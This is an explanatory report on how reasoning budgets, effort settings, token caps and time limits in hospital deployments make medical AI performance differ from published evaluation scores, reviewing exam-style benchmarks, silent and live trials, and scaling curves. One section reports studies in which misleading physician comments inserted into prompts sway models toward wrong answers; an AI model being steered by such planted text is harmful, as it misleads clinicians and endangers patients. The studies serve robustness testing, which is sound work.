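# Compute limits in clinical use and what they do to medical AI evaluations

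## How medical AI is tested and how it is run in clinics

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Hospitals and clinics use these models to answer questions about patients, summarize records, draft notes and check staff decisions. Software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations is called clinical decision support. Researchers publish test scores for these systems, often after allowing the model a lot of computation for each case. Less computation is available in daily use because staff cannot wait long, each request costs money, and many users may share one machine. The system a clinician consults can therefore use less computation per patient than the tested system did per case, even when both have the same model name.

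### How a language model produces an answer

Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. For example, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) splits "Unreal!" into three tokens, "Un", "real" and "!". To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and this randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers on different runs.

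Each new token has to wait for the one before it, so time grows with length. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for customers of its cloud service, gives the relation:

total time = time to first token + (average time between tokens × number of tokens generated)

Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving a usable answer. It depends more on the length of the answer than on the length of the question, because a model can read tokens in parallel but usually generates them one at a time. It also depends on load, because short requests can wait behind long ones.

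A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. For a patient with chest pain, the steps might list possible causes, compare each with the laboratory values and rule some out. The model computes each new token from the preceding text, including the steps already written, so later steps can build on earlier ones and extra reasoning can change the answer. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide to one of its settings, warns customers that using fewer tokens reduces capability somewhat.

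Reasoning steps are made of ordinary tokens, which take as long to generate as the tokens in the answer. Suppose a model needs half a second to produce its first token and a hundredth of a second for each one generated. A 300-token answer arrives after 3.5 seconds. If the model first writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer arrives after 63.5 seconds. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, they may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, so 6,000 is not extreme.

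OpenAI's API customers pay for reasoning tokens as output, although they cannot see them. According to its November 2026 price list, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models. The 300 visible tokens in the example would therefore cost 1.5 cents and the 6,000 reasoning tokens 30 cents. This is trivial for one patient, but a hospital that runs the model on every note may have to choose its settings based on what it can afford. A hospital with its own server does not pay per token, but the server can produce only so many tokens per second, so long reasoning for one user leaves less capacity for others.

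Hospitals and suppliers can limit a model's reasoning in several ways. A reasoning budget is the number of tokens a model may or must use on intermediate steps. Reasoning effort is a looser control, a supplier's setting with levels such as low, medium or high that influences how much a model reasons without fixing a token count. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A token cap is a strict limit on the reasoning and answer combined. Output stops when the total reaches the cap, sometimes before the first visible word. Truncation means stopping a model's output at a token or time limit before it has finished.

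### Kinds of medical evaluation

Tests made of exam questions take the fewest resources to run. In MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, the model picks an option and a program compares it with the answer key. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes HealthBench as a test that presents multi-turn conversations and grades the model's free-text replies against rubrics, which are lists of criteria written by physicians.

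Other studies compare models with physicians on the same written cases. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, an article on a Stanford-Harvard review of the field, mentions one that compared an AI system with attending physicians at fixed decision points in emergency department cases. In such studies, someone has already gathered and written up the facts of each case, and no patient is waiting.

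In a silent trial, the system runs where it is meant to be used, on current patients' data, but the staff who treat them do not see its output. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, developers ran a silent trial of a model that predicts length of stay (a conventional machine-learning model, not a language model) on 1,052 admissions over six months of 2024. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that they stored each prediction and later compared it with the actual length of stay. The way silent trials are run varies a good deal. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), researchers who reviewed silent trials complained that some used measures with no clinical value and that no formal guidelines exist.

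In a live trial, the model's output reaches people who can act on it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized clinical officers at 16 Kenyan facilities to an electronic record with or without help from a language model, then counted treatment failures within 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o and that it checked the officers' notes in the background as they typed. Smaller live studies may have no comparison group. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults described their complaints to a chat system up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while human supervisors watched every exchange.

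Live trials are rare. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,857 used simulated scenarios, together 77 percent. Another 1,048 used real patient data, but only 19 of those were prospective randomized trials. Most of the evidence therefore comes from settings where a slow answer doesn't hold up care. Even a silent trial can hide a delay, because its predictions are stored rather than shown to clinicians, and taking ten minutes instead of ten seconds doesn't affect the results unless the investigators impose the clinic's time limit.

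### The parts of a configuration

A configuration is everything that determines how a model runs. The table lists its parts and how laboratory tests and hospital installations tend to differ on each, though some tests and hospitals don't fit the pattern.

| Part | Laboratory test | Hospital installation |
|---|---|---|
| Version | One fixed version | The version that the supplier or hospital currently serves, which may change |
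| Numerical precision | The precision of the developer's release or service | Sometimes fewer bits per weight, to fit the hospital's own hardware |
| Reasoning effort | High, or several levels side by side | The supplier's default, or a lower level for speed |
| Token cap | Large enough that few answers reach it | Smaller, to hold down waiting time and cost |
| Time limit | None, or a long one | A limit that staff can tolerate, or a time-out in the connecting software |
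| Number of samples | One, or several with a vote | Usually one |
| Retrieved text | None, or a fixed collection | Hospital documents and the patient's record |
| Tools | None, or a set that the researchers chose | A set that the hospital fixes and may restrict by user |

Quantization stores a model's weights, the numbers it computes with, in fewer bits. This saves memory and time but can make its answers worse. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) lists latency, memory and stability under quantization among the conditions for clinical use.

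Evaluations may sample several answers per case for two different reasons. Researchers who run each case three times and average the scores are estimating how good a single answer typically is, and a single answer is what a clinician gets. Under self-consistency, the system draws several independent answers and returns the most common one, so the score describes a system that uses several times as much compute per case as one that answers once.

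Developers who need fast responses may change both the model and its settings. Anthropic's sample code for time-sensitive applications uses Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, at low effort with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Software between the user and the model can also impose limits. Microsoft warns that many programs cancel requests that run too long.

Test settings differ from deployment settings at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run on the hospital's closed network since September 2026. The system uses Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download. To choose among candidate models, the team tested each on licensing examination questions, with and without reasoning, at temperature 0. They generated one response per question, with a cap of 32,768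 tokens.

In the hospital, up to 16 requests share the server. A small draft model proposes tokens and the main model verifies them, which in principle speeds up answers without changing them. The hospital gives the model a fixed set of tools. It allows only administrators and designated groups to use subagents (extra runs of the model that take over part of a task) because each one adds load.

In some respects, the hospital's version matches or exceeds the tested one. The deployed system can take in 262,144 tokens of text at once, compared with 131,072 in the examination runs with reasoning. A separate test on hospital documents allowed 1,800 seconds and 90 tool calls per question, which is longer than most clinicians would wait, but it left out image input, which the deployed system offers. Precision was the same in testing and deployment. Kimi K2.6's developer distributes it at 4 bits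 per weight, and at 16 bits its roughly one trillion weights would need nearly twice the server's graphics memory.

### The compute gap

The compute gap is the difference in performance between the tested and the deployed configuration on the same cases:

compute gap = A(tested configuration) − A(deployed configuration)

Here A is any performance measure for which higher is better, such as the share of correct diagnoses or a rubric score. Its definition must specify how to score a case in which no answer arrives. Enda and colleagues counted time-outs and technical failures as wrong answers. An analyst who drops them measures performance only on the cases that finished, so the gap looks smaller than it is for a clinician who received no answer.

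The gap can be zero, such as when the cases are so easy that a short answer does as well as a long one. It can also be negative, because a hospital may supply documents that were missing from the laboratory test, and because long reasoning sometimes leads away from a correct first answer. Since the definition covers the whole configuration, including retrieved text and tools, finding which limit caused a gap requires changing one part at a time.

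Two configurations can also have similar average accuracy and still differ on many individual cases. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, only the tested configuration is right on 60 and only the deployed one is right on 40. The gap is (60 − 40) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points, but the choice of configuration would determine whether 100 patients received a correct verdict. This is why McKinney and colleagues recommend pairing, which means comparing models on identical cases. They also recommend repeated runs, because some answers change by chance even when the settings stay the same.

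Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases are urgent. If the deployed configuration gets 9 more routine cases right and 9 fewer urgent ones, the average gap is exactly zero, while accuracy on urgent cases has dropped by 9 points. These numbers are invented, but there is a reason to expect losses to cluster. Reasoning models, as OpenAI describes them, use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, so a cap that leaves simple cases untouched may interrupt the hard ones. (Hard for the model and urgent for the patient are different properties, and an evaluation would have to report each.)

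Results can also fail to carry over for reasons unrelated to computation. A system built and tested at one hospital may suit that hospital's patients, equipment and record-keeping but not another's. The inputs can change even if the patients do not. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an eye-screening system that rejected images or timed out in Thai clinics because of poor lighting and slow internet connections. In a log that records only failures, a time-out from a slow network may look the same as one from slow reasoning.

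Users also leave out symptoms, misread replies or ignore good advice. *Accountability for large language models in health care* cites a report in which members of the public using a language model mostly failed to identify the right condition. A benchmark that gives the model a complete written case cannot measure that kind of failure.

When a hospital's results fall short of a published score, all of these causes may be at work:

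published score − clinic score = compute gap + effect of different patients + effect of different users

The sum is exact if one changes the configuration first, then the patients, then the users, and measures A after each change. A hospital that knows only the two scores on the left cannot recover the terms on the right. These terms may cancel, as when easier patients make up for shorter reasoning. A comparison isolates the effect of compute only if it holds cases and users fixed and changes the configuration. The result applies only to those cases, since short reasoning might leave a model's score on exam questions unchanged but lower it considerably on the hospital's own patients.

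Researchers can hold the user fixed for a single question by sending identical text to both configurations. This is harder in conversations, because what a patient types next depends on the last reply. Researchers can replay recorded conversations up to a chosen point or use simulated patients that follow a script, though McKinney and colleagues caution that simulated users usually need to be validated too.

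The gap is hidden because the model name stays the same while the settings differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, has five effort levels, from low to max. Default levels also vary between models. A request that leaves effort unset runs at high on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 but at medium on its successor, Opus 5.5. Even the same level can produce a different amount of reasoning, as it does in Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, because Anthropic recalibrated the levels between them. When a publication or product description omits these settings, a clinician cannot tell from the model name whether the published score applies to the configuration in use.

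## How accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning

Failing to disclose a model's effort level matters only if accuracy depends on how much the model reasons. In published experiments, extra reasoning has raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in one setting and lowered it by more than 10 in another. Nearly all the medical results come from multiple-choice exam-style questions, and none come from live care. They measure how often a model picks the right answer, which is only part of what a clinician needs.

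### One model, with and without the relevant abstract

*The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (2026) has the most detailed figures. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula tested five models from Google's Gemma family, which a hospital can download and run on its own machines. The models have 1, 4 or 27 billion parameters (weights), and two of them, called MedGemma, had extra training on medical material.

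Each model answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, and by majority vote over five answers (self-consistency). Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also devised a method that forces a minimum amount of reasoning. If the model's reasoning has fewer words than the budget, software sends back the question and the reasoning so far with an instruction to keep reflecting, and repeats this until the total reaches the budget. A clinic's token cap instead sets a maximum. The paper gives its budgets in tokens but approximates them by counting words, so a budget of 1,024 is closer to 1,400 true tokens.

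The table gives the accuracy of MedGemma 27B in percent. MIRAGE is a set of 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five older collections. PubMedQA has 1,000 questions about research findings, each answerable from the abstract of a published article. The 655 board questions come from Israel's 2022 residency examinations.

| Way of answering | MIRAGE, no text supplied | PubMedQA, no abstract | PubMedQA, abstract supplied | Israeli board questions |
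|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 59.9 | 43.3 | 74.7 | 48.1 |
| Step by step | 61.7 | 35.3 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| Vote of five | 76.9 | 42.1 | 75.2 | 57.3 |
| At least 128 words | 58.1 | 42.6 | 76.1 | 51.0 |
| At least 256 | 65.1 | 43.2 | 74.4 | 51.1 |
| At least 512 | 75.1 | 45.2 | 73.0 | 56.9 |
| At least 768 | 77.3 | 47.8 | 71.6 | 58.6 |
| At least 1,024 | 80.1 | 50.0 | 70.1 | 60.3 |
| 95% margin | ±1.2 | ±2.9 | ±2.9 | ±4.1 |

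On MIRAGE, accuracy rose from 58.1% with the smallest budget for forced reasoning to 80.1% with the largest. Direct answers, given without reasoning, were 59.9% accurate, so the smallest budget brought no improvement and the largest added about 20 points.

No other model gained as much. Over the same range of budgets, the general 27B model rose from 62.1% to 66.8%, the two 4B models levelled off at around 50%, and the 1B model rose from 37.1% to 46.2%. Ordinary step-by-step prompting lowered the 1B model's accuracy from 34.6% to 27.7%. On the Israeli questions, MedGemma 27B gained 9 points between the smallest and largest budgets, while the general 27B model gained nothing. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula chose that examination because its questions are less likely to be in the models' training data. MedGemma's smaller gain there may therefore be a better guide to unfamiliar cases, although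 the margin of error is wide.

MedGemma 27B should score nearly the same with a 128-word floor as in the step-by-step condition. The first round uses the step-by-step prompt, and most answers should have cleared the floor in that round, since the model needed 4.1 rounds on average to reach 1,024 words, or about 250 words a round. Yet on MIRAGE it scored 58.1% with the floor and 61.7% in the step-by-step condition. Its gain on MIRAGE is therefore 18 points when measured from the step-by-step score, rather than 22. For MedGemma 4B with the abstract supplied, the gap between the two conditions is much larger (75.2% against 56.2%). Some of the differences between budgets may therefore have causes other than the length of the reasoning.

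PubMedQA offers the cleanest comparison because the model and questions stay the same and only the inclusion of the abstract changes. Without the abstract, more reasoning raised accuracy from 42.6% to 50.0%. With it, accuracy fell from 77.4% under ordinary step-by-step prompting to 70.1% at the largest reasoning budget. The other four models lost between 8 and 13 points from their best setting, though picking the best of eight settings after the fact slightly exaggerates the loss. The abstract still helped much more than the extra reasoning, since even 70.1% is 20 points above the best score without it.

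Counting the answers that change during reasoning helps to explain the reversal. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of those that later turn wrong, and g the share of wrong first answers that later turn right. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × g − p × f

If 58% of first answers are right (p = 0.58), extra reasoning raises accuracy as long as g, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is more than about 1.4 times f, the share of right answers it makes wrong. If 75% are right, g must be more than three times f. A good abstract raises p, which leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that could become wrong.

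Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula measured how often initially correct answers turned wrong in two cases. For MedGemma 27B on MIRAGE, only 1.8% did. If the model's first answers were about as accurate as its answers at 128 words, these changes lowered accuracy by roughly 1 point, and the net gain of 22 points means that more than half of the wrong answers turned right. For MedGemma 4B on PubMedQA with the abstract, 13.2% of initially correct answers turned wrong. The same arithmetic gives a loss of about 10 points. Accuracy fell by slightly more than that, from 75.2% to 63.8%, which implies that almost no wrong answers turned right.

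The 1.8% and 13.2% figures come from different models answering different questions, so the difference between them does not isolate the effect of the abstract. The 4B model may be less stable. Comparing one model's flip rates on PubMedQA with and without the abstract would show the abstract's effect.

Voting over five samples avoided most of the accuracy loss caused by forcing the models to reason longer. With the abstract, MedGemma 27B scored 75.2% and MedGemma 4B scored 74.3% this way, using about as many output tokens as the longest forced reasoning. The samples are independent, so an error in one does not carry over into the others.

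These results suggest that a published score from long reasoning without documents could be too low or too high for a hospital whose system retrieves documents, because the retrieved text may raise accuracy while the long reasoning lowers it. However, the experiment always supplied the right abstract. A real search sometimes returns the wrong document, and extra reasoning might then help the model reject it.

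### Three proposed curves

To estimate how much accuracy it would lose with a smaller reasoning budget, a hospital needs a curve that predicts accuracy at untested budgets. Researchers have proposed a logarithmic curve, one that levels off, and one that rises to a peak and then falls.

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, fitted the logarithmic curve. They ran two families of downloadable reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions, with budgets from no reasoning to unlimited reasoning. Their formula is

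Accuracy = a ln(T + 1) + b ln(M) + c

where T is the number of reasoning tokens, M is the model's size in billions of parameters, and c depends on how hard the questions are. Once T is large, every doubling of the budget adds the same amount, about 0.69 × a. Going from 128 to 256 tokens therefore helps as much as going from 2,048 to 4,096. This fits their observation that accuracy rose quickly up to 256 tokens and slowly beyond 512.

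The published coefficients do not fit the published results, though. With a = 0.08, the formula predicts a gain of 0.08 × ln(257), or 44 points, by 256 tokens. Bi and colleagues report total gains of 5 to 10 points for larger models and 15 to 20 for smaller ones. Base-10 logarithms would give 19 points, but the paper's other calculations use natural logarithms. The logarithmic shape may still be right, but these coefficients are not reliable enough to forecast a loss in accuracy. The formula also has no ceiling, so it predicts accuracy above 100% once the budget is large enough.

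In one of their cases, the largest Qwen3 model did worse with a moderate reasoning budget than with no reasoning or no limit, a pattern that average accuracy can hide. The patient is a 39-year-old woman with progressive nerve damage, newly found diabetes and an abnormal blood protein. The answer key gives the protein as the cause. Her symptoms began six months before anyone found high blood sugar, so diabetes is a less likely cause, though a tempting one. The model chose the protein with no reasoning and with 64 or 128 tokens. At 256 and 512 tokens it named several causes, including diabetes. At 1,024 tokens and with no limit it again gave only the protein.

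Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula fitted a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off:

A(T) = A₀ + D × (1 − e^(−T/s))

A₀ is the accuracy of a direct answer, D is the largest possible gain, and s sets how quickly accuracy rises with T. When T equals s, the model has gained 63% of D. For MedGemma 27B on MIRAGE, the published values are A₀ = 59.9, D = 22.0 and s = 350. With these values, the formula gives the following results.

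| Budget | Predicted (%) | Observed (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 8.5 |
| 256 | 71.3 | 65.1 | 6.2 |
| 512 | 76.8 | 75.1 | 1.7 |
| 768 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 80.7 | 80.1 | 0.6 |

The paper reports a mean error of 0.8 points for its fits, but for this model the curve from its published values is off by 3.8 points on average, with the largest errors at small budgets. No choice of values would make the curve fit the start of the data, because a saturating exponential with a positive gain never drops below A₀, and the observed accuracy did.

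A logarithmic curve does no better there. Drawn through the observed points at 128 and 1,024, it passes fairly close to the points between them, but it predicts about 7% accuracy with no reasoning, while the direct answer scored 59.9%. Both formulas fail at the short budgets a clinic with a tight limit would use. Measuring accuracy at the intended budget is safer than estimating it from either curve.

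Neither formula allows accuracy to fall as reasoning grows, which it did when the abstract was present. A curve with a peak adds a penalty:

A(T) = R(T) − d × max(0, T − T*)

R(T) is any rising curve, T* is the budget at which harm begins, and d is the loss per extra token. Researchers often call this harm "overthinking". Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that, when the abstract is supplied, T* is between zero and about 256 words, depending on the model, and the loss is 0.8 to 1.6 points per 100 words beyond it.

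Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, put the best budget much higher, at around 4,000 tokens. They trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions with worked reasoning, then tested them on a range of medical question sets with different token budgets. Accuracy rose with the budget on most sets, but it is less clear whether it falls after 4,000 tokens. In the abstract, they write that performance may degrade beyond that point, but in the results section they describe gains that begin to saturate, which would mean accuracy levels off.

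The evidence of harm in *m1* comes mainly from a different manipulation. Whenever a model tried to end its reasoning, the software replaced the end marker with the word "Wait", so the model had to continue. This helps on mathematics problems, but on medical questions it brought little improvement and sometimes turned right answers wrong. In one example, a girl with Turner syndrome has kidneys fused at their lower ends, and the model had to name the artery that stopped them from rising to their normal position. It correctly named the inferior mesenteric artery after 253 tokens, but when forced to continue, it made a false anatomical claim and changed its answer.

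Huang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge limits how much further reasoning can help. Further steps may expose an algebra mistake because it leaves a contradiction, but a model that has learned the wrong artery can reason at length without finding the error. In another of their examples, the 7B model trained on 1,000 questions wrote the longest reasoning and still got the answer wrong because it lacked a fact about the blood supply of the nose. The same model trained on 23,000 questions had learned the fact and needed only a short argument. This would also explain why retrieved text can improve accuracy more than additional reasoning does.

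The peaks at 200 words and 4,000 tokens are easier to reconcile given how much each model usually writes. The Gemma models write only 100 to 200 words of reasoning at a time unless software makes them continue, whereas the m1 models were trained on worked examples that typically run to about 1,000 tokens. Forcing a model to reason well past its usual length also differs from allowing it to write more if it needs to.

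Averaging can also hide a peak in accuracy. Suppose accuracy on half the questions in a test is highest at 200 tokens of reasoning, while accuracy on the other half keeps improving up to 4,000. Overall accuracy may rise all the way to 4,000 tokens even though accuracy on the first half falls after 200. The best token budget for a clinic would then depend on its mix of cases, which is unlikely to match the test's.

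### Hard questions, calculations and images

*Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (2026), from a team at Yonsei University in Seoul, tested how the effect varies with the task. The team gave downloadable models more than 5,500 text questions and 7,000 questions with images, and varied the maximum length of the output. A model could stop early, but if it reached the limit without answering, the software forced it to answer. This resembles a clinic's token cap more closely than a forced minimum does.

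Models without special training in reasoning typically wrote 500 to 1,000 tokens even when the limit allowed more, so their accuracy soon stopped changing as the limit rose. For such a model, a cap of 2,000 tokens does not reduce accuracy.

Reasoning models gained more from a larger token limit on hard questions than on easy ones. Most gained little or nothing on PubMedQA, which the team rated the easiest set when its abstracts were supplied. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions with ten options each, they wrote more and scored higher. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models adjusted their own token use, writing little on easy questions even when the limit was generous. An average over easy questions would therefore understate how much a tight limit lowers accuracy on hard ones.

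The Yonsei team also tried repeated revision, using the "Wait" method on two 7B models. Both became less accurate on PubMedQA as the number of revisions grew. With more revisions, m1 produced the right answer at some point on more questions but ended with it on fewer, because it replaced correct answers with wrong ones. On the hardest question set, however, m1 did best with revision alone.

Longer reasoning also improved accuracy on calculations. In MedCalc-Bench, a model reads a patient note and calculates a number, such as a risk score or a drug dose. Both 7B models improved with more revision and did best with one long, uninterrupted chain of steps. Medically trained models usually scored below general-purpose ones on this test, although they did better on most question answering. A hospital that picks a medical model for its exam scores may therefore lose accuracy on calculations, and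 a short token cap would lower it further.

Raising the reasoning limit helped less on image questions than on text questions. Most of the models that accept images did not write more when the limit rose. On 5,000 simple image questions, accuracy stayed flat for most of them. On 2,000 expert-level image questions, a few large models improved, but by much less than text models did on text. Some of that improvement may not have come from the images. One large model, QVQ, scored higher on the expert questions than on the simple ones because it often failed to read the picture and the expert questions contained more written clues.

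*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) found a similar result using 50 difficult scans and X-rays. It asked for a single diagnosis from the image alone, with no options to choose from. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% at low reasoning effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high. Its mean response time rose sixfold between low and high effort, so it almost certainly did reason longer. Board-certified radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%.

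With 50 cases, each case is worth 2 points, so the study could easily have missed a true gain of several points. But more reasoning seems unlikely to fix the kind of errors that Datta and colleagues describe. In one case, GPT-5 overlooked a visibly swollen ureter and reported cysts in normal kidneys. It then diagnosed polycystic kidney disease, which would have been reasonable if the cysts had been real. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones may read images better. The result does show that a model can score almost as well at low effort as in a published high-effort evaluation when its main difficulty is something other than reasoning.

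### Effort levels and longer wrong answers

The largest comparison of effort settings on medical tasks is in *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical benchmarks. It tested two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on the tasks with checkable answers. The score is a win rate, which measures how a model compares with the dozens of others tested rather than its accuracy.

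| Model | Low | Medium | High | Processor hours, low / medium / high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20b | 0.482 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 1.1 / 2.8 / 22.2 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 0.552 | 0.577 | 0.587 | 2.6 / 5.5 / 39.0 |

Each increase in reasoning effort improved results, but the step to high effort helped less than the step to medium and took seven to eight times as much computing. For the larger model, dropping from high to medium lowered the win rate by only 0.01. More reasoning improved results on every benchmark except PubMedQA and a test in which the right choice is "none of the above".

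In three separate experiments, extra reasoning did not improve accuracy on PubMedQA when the abstracts were provided. The experiments controlled reasoning in different ways (a forced minimum, a maximum length and an effort setting), so the result is less likely to be an artefact of one method. However, it comes from a single dataset, whose yes, no or maybe questions do not resemble those a clinician would ask about a long patient record.

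Warner and colleagues also found that models tend to write more tokens on questions they get wrong. This is probably because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, not because long reasoning causes errors. The same gpt-oss models that wrote longer reasoning on their wrong answers still scored higher overall at high effort. For the same reason, when models set their own reasoning length, accuracy will fall as length increases even where more reasoning helps. Measuring the effect of reasoning requires an experiment that sets the budget or the effort and uses the same questions at each setting.

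These comparisons leave out most free-text work. *Medmarks* covers the gpt-oss models only at high effort on its open-ended tasks, which include HealthBench. Lowering the effort might barely change a multiple-choice score but cause a written care plan to omit a warning or a follow-up step that a rubric would count.

### Misleading text in the prompt

In clinical use, a prompt may contain someone's mistaken opinion. The Yonsei team simulated this by adding a comment from another physician in favour of the wrong option that GPT-4o judged most plausible. The comment was either tentative or confident, and the physician was either a "novice" or an "expert". The two 7B models lost accuracy, and the physician's claimed expertise mattered in particular.

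More computation recovered some of the lost accuracy. On the easier licensing-style questions, both models could return to roughly the accuracy they had without the comment, but a large gap remained on expert-level questions. The best way to use the extra computation depended on the model. A token budget 16 times larger worked for m1, which already produces long reasoning, but it did little for HuatuoGPT-o1, which produces short reasoning, and sometimes lowered its accuracy. HuatuoGPT-o1 did better with a mixture of revision and voting.

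Not every larger commercial model becomes more resistant to misleading text with more reasoning effort. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) compares accuracy on clean medical questions with the rate at which focused misleading text leads a model to a wrong answer.

| Model | Change in effort | Clean accuracy (%) | Success of misleading text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
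| GPT-5.4 | None to medium | 74.9 to 81.3 | 39.6 to 36.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low to high | 83.1 to 83.5 | 61.7 to 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | To medium | 71.0 to 77.6 | 37.5 to 54.0 |

The Flash-Lite result is the most worrying. With medium effort, the model scored more than 6 points higher on clean questions, but misleading text swayed it over half the time instead of just over a third. A hospital whose records often contain wrong working diagnoses could therefore do worse by deploying the setting with the higher published score. GPT-5.4 did better on both measures with more reasoning. A hospital that chose it because of its score at medium effort, then ran it with reasoning off, would face a compute gap of 6.4 points on these questions.

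### Newer models

The most recent comparisons of effort levels, from October and November 2026, are not medical. They can show whether the general pattern still holds for stronger models, but not how large the effect would be on clinical questions.

The strongest models still benefit from more reasoning effort on difficult work. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data-analysis tasks like those companies do. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort, gaining between 1.9 and 11.5 points from high to extra-high. Other models stopped improving earlier. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3 at low effort, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high, though the final drop is small enough to be chance.

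How much a model gains from more reasoning can depend on the difficulty of the task. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 gained 20.6 points when it went from no reasoning to low effort. On most questions, accuracy then rose only slightly, from 97.7% at low effort to 99.9% at high. On the longest questions, it rose from 64.5% at low effort to 85.0% at medium and 94.0% at high. A developer who tested only the shorter questions would conclude that low effort is enough.

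More reasoning effort can still lower accuracy, as *CaveBench* (2026) found with image-based physics puzzles. Between low and high effort, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 74.0% for Sol, an OpenAI model, but fell from 15.5% to 8.0% for a Gemini model. Sol's results also varied by puzzle. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a puzzle about stress patterns in loaded material, with only ten trials of each.

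Overall gains also hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that a model called Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low. It gained 21 and lost 5, failing all four attempts on each of the 5. On a benchmark of command-line work, all eight models tested failed some tasks at their highest effort that they had solved at their lowest. Chance explains part of this, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail four attempts in a row about 32% of the time. If a clinic raises the effort after a safety check, the system can fail cases it had passed.

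Newer models might also come to need less written reasoning. A model does a great deal of computation for every token it reads or writes, and none of it appears as text. If better models do more of their reasoning in this computation, their direct answers should improve and extra written reasoning should add less accuracy. Some results in *Medmarks* fit this idea. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were among the best models while averaging fewer than 500 tokens per question, whereas GLM 4.7, a large downloadable model, averaged more than 2,700 and scored slightly lower. But the two GPT models may simply write more concisely, and both GPT-5.4 on medical questions and the GPT-6 models on data analysis still gained clearly from more reasoning effort.

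If the curve of accuracy against reasoning flattens in newer models, it will probably flatten first on easy questions, which models already answer almost perfectly without reasoning. A good test would give successive models the same medical questions, with reasoning off and at each effort level, and report results for easy and hard questions separately. Until someone has tested a model this way, a curve measured on its predecessor is weak evidence of how the model will perform under a compute limit.

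### When less reasoning costs accuracy

| Effect of less reasoning | Conditions | Measurement | Source and kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss | Knowledge questions without supporting text; medically trained 27B model | 80.1% at 1,024 words, 58.1% at 128 | Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula; exam questions |
| Large loss | Very long chains of logic; GPT-5.4 | 94.0% at high effort, 64.5% at low | *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*; not medical |
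| Loss, size varies by model | Expert-level questions and calculations; reasoning models | Accuracy rises with the token limit | Yonsei team; exam questions and patient notes |
| Moderate loss | Clean medical questions; GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off | 81.3% at medium effort, 74.9% with none | *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context*; medical questions |
| Small loss | Mixed medical tasks; gpt-oss 120b | Win rate 0.587 at high effort, 0.577 at medium | Warner and colleagues; mostly exam questions |
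| No clear loss | Hard diagnoses from a single image; GPT-5 | 26% at high effort, 25% at low | Datta and colleagues; 50 selected cases |
| No loss | Models without reasoning training, with a cap above about 1,000 tokens | Models leave the extra room unused | Yonsei team; exam questions |
| Gain | Correct abstract supplied; MedGemma 27B | 70.1% at 1,024 words, 76.1% at 128 | Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula; research questions |

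## What happens when reasoning is cut off

A model running at low reasoning effort writes a short argument and reaches a conclusion. A model that hits a token cap or time limit may use the same number of tokens and still have no answer, because it was cut off mid-argument, perhaps halfway through ruling out the second of four diagnoses.

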